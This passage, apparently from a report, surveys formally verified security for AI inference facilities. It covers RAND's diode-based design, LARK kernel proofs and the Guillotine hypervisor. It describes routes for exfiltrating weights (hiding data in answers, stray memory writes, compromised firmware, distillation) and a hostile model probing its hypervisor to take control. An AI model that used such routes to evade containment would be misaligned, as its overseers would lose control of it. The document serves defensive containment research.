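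The receiver can't confirm that a message has arrived, so the sender has to repeat messages or add error-correcting data. If the link loses a fraction p of messages at random, the chance of losing all k copies of a message is p^k. With a 1% loss rate and three copies, that chance is one in a million.

Inference requires data to flow in as requests and out as answers, so diodes can't prevent someone from hiding pieces of the weights in the answers. But they can force all outgoing data through one place, where a small program can check it. Such a program suits formal verification well, and RAND wants formally verified protocols for communication between realms.

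### One request, from question to answer

A simplified facility might have an entry realm, a model realm and an exit realm, with one-way links from each to the next. A request would go through these steps:

1. The user's question arrives in the entry realm over an encrypted connection.
2. A program called the entry gate confirms that the question is plain text of a permitted length, then sends it through the first diode.
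3. Accelerators in the model realm produce an answer.
4. The answer passes through the second diode to the exit gate, which pads it to a fixed size.
5. The exit gate releases it to the user at a scheduled time.

The exit gate has to satisfy a rule such as this:

`answers released ≤ requests accepted`

If every answer has N bits, at most N bits can leave per request. At 10,000 requests a day and 16,000 bits (about 2,000 characters) per answer, extracting a terabyte of weights would take about 137 years.

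The exit gate needs a reliable count of the requests. If the model realm supplied the count, an attacker who controlled that realm could invent requests and send out extra answers. To prevent this, a third diode runs directly from the entry gate to the exit gate. The proof can then treat the model realm's behaviour as arbitrary, much as Moon and Varshney treated the model's output, so the limit holds even if a hostile model has taken over every machine in its realm.

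| Part of the facility | What it has to do | Basis for relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry gate | admit only text of a permitted length | proof |
| Exit gate | release one fixed-size answer per request at most | proof |
| Diodes | carry data one way | physical restriction |
| Building | keep people from carrying weights out | physical restriction and trust in the few staff |
| Accelerators, drivers and firmware | keep one user's data out of another's answer | trust |
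| Suppliers and the people who load the model | deliver the intended hardware and weights | trust |

Nothing in the table makes the model's answers true or harmless. If a user runs a program the model wrote, the program acts outside the facility. An attacker can also pose as an ordinary user, collect many answers and train another model to imitate the first. Gekker and colleagues call this an open problem for many uses of AI, even when hardware protects the weights perfectly.

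### Why the design leaves so much out

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) appears to describe an earlier stage of the same project, and Comer works at RAND. Comer and Young started from the losses the facility must prevent rather than from a list of possible attacks. They then listed the steps needed to run a model, removed as many as they could, and worked out what each remaining controller must and must not do.

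The resulting design is a facility with custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, restricted physical deliveries and few people on site. It would run intermittently, and its users would have to tolerate delays. Comer and Young compare it to a factory. They see "limited upside" in the usual approach of adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre.

Each omission also makes proofs easier. If Heiser's rule holds and proof effort grows with the square of the specification's size, halving the specification cuts the effort by three-quarters. Keeping the software unchanged removes most proof maintenance, because a proof stays valid until someone changes the program. If users accept delays, the gates can run on a single processor core, which avoids concurrency problems, and release answers on a schedule that hides timing. If the realms are separate machines, their isolation doesn't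 depend on a hypervisor.

The design has serious drawbacks. Engineers can't quickly repair a flaw in fixed software, and each new model has to arrive by restricted delivery. A coding agent that needs to download packages or test a program against an outside service couldn't do its job there. RAND acknowledges that these constraints limit the design's use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Emergency response is an odd choice if the final design kept the intermittent availability, because people in an emergency can rarely wait.

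RAND says proven technologies are enough to build a secure inference data centre today. That seems right for diodes, gates and guarded buildings. It is less clear how much anyone could prove about the accelerators, which have to process both the weights and the users' data.

### The parts of a laboratory that resist proof

A research laboratory couldn't remove most of what RAND's design removes. Accelerator drivers and firmware are large, highly privileged and often partly secret, and they change with each generation of chips. The security company Eclypsium and the chip maker NVIDIA demonstrated how an attacker who compromises the infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without traditional security controls detecting it (Eclypsium, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, 2026). Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, but NVIDIA's involvement makes the warning more credible.

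Compilers for AI programs are also hard to verify because they have to keep up with new chips and new kinds of model, whereas CompCert's developers had a stable language. A cluster scheduler, which decides where each job runs, has to coordinate thousands of machines that can fail at any time. Even a correct scheduler could put a secret job beside an untrusted one if the policy allowed it.

Research code changes daily, so a proof about yesterday's version may not apply today. It makes more sense to treat this code as untrusted and verify the boundary around it.

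An engineer can check an ordinary program by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing the two files, but this doesn't work for a trained model. As *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains, repeating a training run wouldn't produce exactly the same weights, so a mismatch wouldn't show that anyone had tampered with the model. People therefore have to trust whoever certifies the training. An attacker who compromised the training system or the certification could obtain a valid certificate for a sabotaged model.

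AI is reducing the effort that some of this work takes. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person with consumer AI subscriptions built a system in five weeks, from the application down to a chip design ready for manufacture, and verified every layer to some degree. The author is a specialist in formal methods and doesn't claim that others could do the same. The result makes a purpose-built facility like RAND's look more practical, but it is weaker evidence that AI could help verify an existing driver written by someone else.

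Keystone, a British-funded project, aims to produce model-serving software with machine-checked guarantees, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). One of its concerns is isolation between customers whose requests share an accelerator. RAND's facility would need this isolation too.

### LARK: proofs for accelerator programs

Researchers have made more progress with the programs that run on the accelerators. An AI model's arithmetic consists of operations such as multiplying matrices, and each has its own small, heavily optimised program, called a GPU kernel (unrelated to an operating-system kernel). *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proves that a GPU kernel matches a simple reference version written in PyTorch, a standard AI library.

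For each programming language, people first write a Lean description of the accelerator and its operations, then compare it with real hardware. A fixed translator uses this description to turn each new program into a mathematical model. AI agents divide the model into segments, and Lean checks that the division hasn't changed what the program does. Finally, the agents prove that each segment matches the corresponding part of the reference.

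The theorem has roughly this form:

`memory holds input x ⟹ the program finishes without a fault, and output = reference(x)` for every input x

The rest of the memory can contain anything at the start, so a program can't satisfy the theorem if its answer depends on data left there by somebody else.

Thousands of threads run at once on an accelerator. LARK treats them as running one after another between barriers, the points where they wait for each other. This is valid only if no thread changes data that another is using between the same two barriers, so LARK first has to prove that none does.

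Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a matrix program of about 300 lines. Its threads copy part of each matrix into shared memory, multiply the parts, and load the next ones. If one barrier is missing, a fast thread may overwrite numbers that a slower thread is still reading. The program can still pass every test on a particular chip if the reads there happen to finish in time. LARK finds two threads that use the same memory cell, which points to where the barrier belongs.

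LARK verified 10 of 12 basic programs in a benchmark using the model GLM 5.3. With Claude Opus 5.5, it verified all five harder programs, which combine several operations. The team also chose ten programs at random from popular open-source serving software. LARK verified nine and found a previously unknown bug in the tenth, where threads interfered with each other.

The theorem has two important limits. First, it assumes exact arithmetic, while real accelerators round. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, `(10^20 − 10^20) + 1` gives 1, but `10^20 + (−10^20 + 1)` gives 0, because the 1 disappears in rounding. LARK treats the two expressions as equal and leaves rounding errors to testing.

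The second limit matters more for containment. The theorem covers what the program puts in its output area, but not whether it also writes elsewhere. A program could multiply two matrices correctly, and so satisfy the theorem, while copying some of the weights to another part of memory, where a second program might read them. Thiergart and colleagues' idea of admitting only accelerator programs that can't leak data would therefore need a stronger theorem, along with some assurance about the driver and firmware.

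Another approach is to design an accelerator that is easier to verify. Gekker and colleagues describe a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would only run models and would have no general instructions for copying memory. Engineers would write the weights once into a separate store, and fixed pathways would keep the weights out of the memory that holds inputs and outputs. The device's small instruction set would also make it a more realistic target for proofs than an ordinary accelerator. The complete module is probably several years away.

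### Guillotine: a design for a hostile model

RAND's design mainly protects a model from people outside. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hypervisor for confining a model that may itself be malicious and capable of threatening humanity.

RAND's researchers worry that an advanced AI model would study the hypervisor and the hardware beneath it for a way to take control. They would therefore design the hypervisor together with the processors, memory, network cards and storage so that the model can't observe or influence the layer that controls it. This could avoid many of the timing leaks that time protection has to remove from existing chips, but it would require building new hardware.

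Guillotine also includes physical fail-safes like those in nuclear power stations. Operators could electromechanically disconnect the network cables or, as a last resort, flood the data centre to destroy the machines.

A fail-safe like this works only if somebody uses it in time. OpenAI's staff let their test continue after an alert, and an agent can send a stolen password in a fraction of a second. A diode restricts the model even when nobody has noticed a problem. The two designs are compatible, and a laboratory that suspected its own model would want both diodes and a way to cut the power.

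### What specialists think

Gekker and colleagues' agenda, published in July, compares formal verification with other ways of improving AI security. After five initial interviews, they held a workshop with 14 people from industry, government and civil society, who rated the importance of proposed projects from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort each would take. The researchers counted existing projects themselves and calculated:

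`cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing projects + 1))`

Before averaging the importance ratings, they converted the five possible scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4. The table shows six of the 68 projects. Disagreement is the standard deviation of a project's original ratings, and its average across all projects was 0.89.

| Project | Importance | Disagreement | Cost-effectiveness |
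|---|---|---|---|
| National policy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.89 | 1.12 | 0.18 |
| Rules for how AI agents interact with the outside world | 46.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Secure weight module | 35.54 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Formal verification | 35.20 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Library of security guidance | 8.75 | 1.06 | 2.29 |

Formal verification ranked tenth in importance in the experts' ratings, then ninth after the researchers merged two projects on sharing information. The project the experts rated is close to this report's subject, as it involves proving that an unaligned AI can't take specific actions, such as copying itself out. They disagreed about it less than about most of the other projects.

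The exact rank means little. Ten raters would produce a score of 35.2 if three gave a 5, five gave a 4 and two gave a 3. If one of the 5s had been a 4, the score would have fallen to 26.2, well outside the top ten.

The low cost-effectiveness score reflects the expected effort and the number of existing projects. The experts estimated the effort before Anthropic and Theorem published their library proofs in October, so their estimate may be too high. But the effort would have to fall about 75-fold for formal verification to match the score of the library of guidance. The experts considered the guidance far less important, but it takes little effort to produce, and a laboratory can easily do both.

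Gekker and colleagues disclose that some of them could profit from their recommendations. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories, and another co-founded Watertight AI, whose products are close to the agenda's proposals on agents and formal verification. RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. The researchers recruited the experts mainly through professional networks, so the group may not represent the field.

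RAND's proposals for formal verification include a proven limit on how much an agent can upload, verified network configurations, and logs that provably record everything. RAND also points out that a laboratory running its own agents needs less privacy from the data centre's operator than a cloud customer does, so the laboratory could inspect traffic in ways that would be unacceptable in a public cloud.

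### What laboratories have announced

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published work on a different form of isolation, known as private or confidential inference. The user sends an encrypted prompt to a protected machine that the provider isn't supposed to be able to look inside. The hardware signs a certificate that identifies the code running there, and the user can check the certificate before sending anything. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November that it was testing this approach. Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic have described how such a system could protect the model's weights as well as the user's data.

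A certificate identifies the code but doesn't prove it correct. The protected machine could run exactly the published program and still leak data through a bug in it. Certificates do complement proofs, because the proofs about Signal apply to one compiled file, and a certificate is a good way to confirm that a server is running such a file.

A laboratory might also use verified isolation without announcing it. Amazon's engine is always on, so any laboratory that rents Graviton5 virtual machines already relies on it for the work it runs on them.
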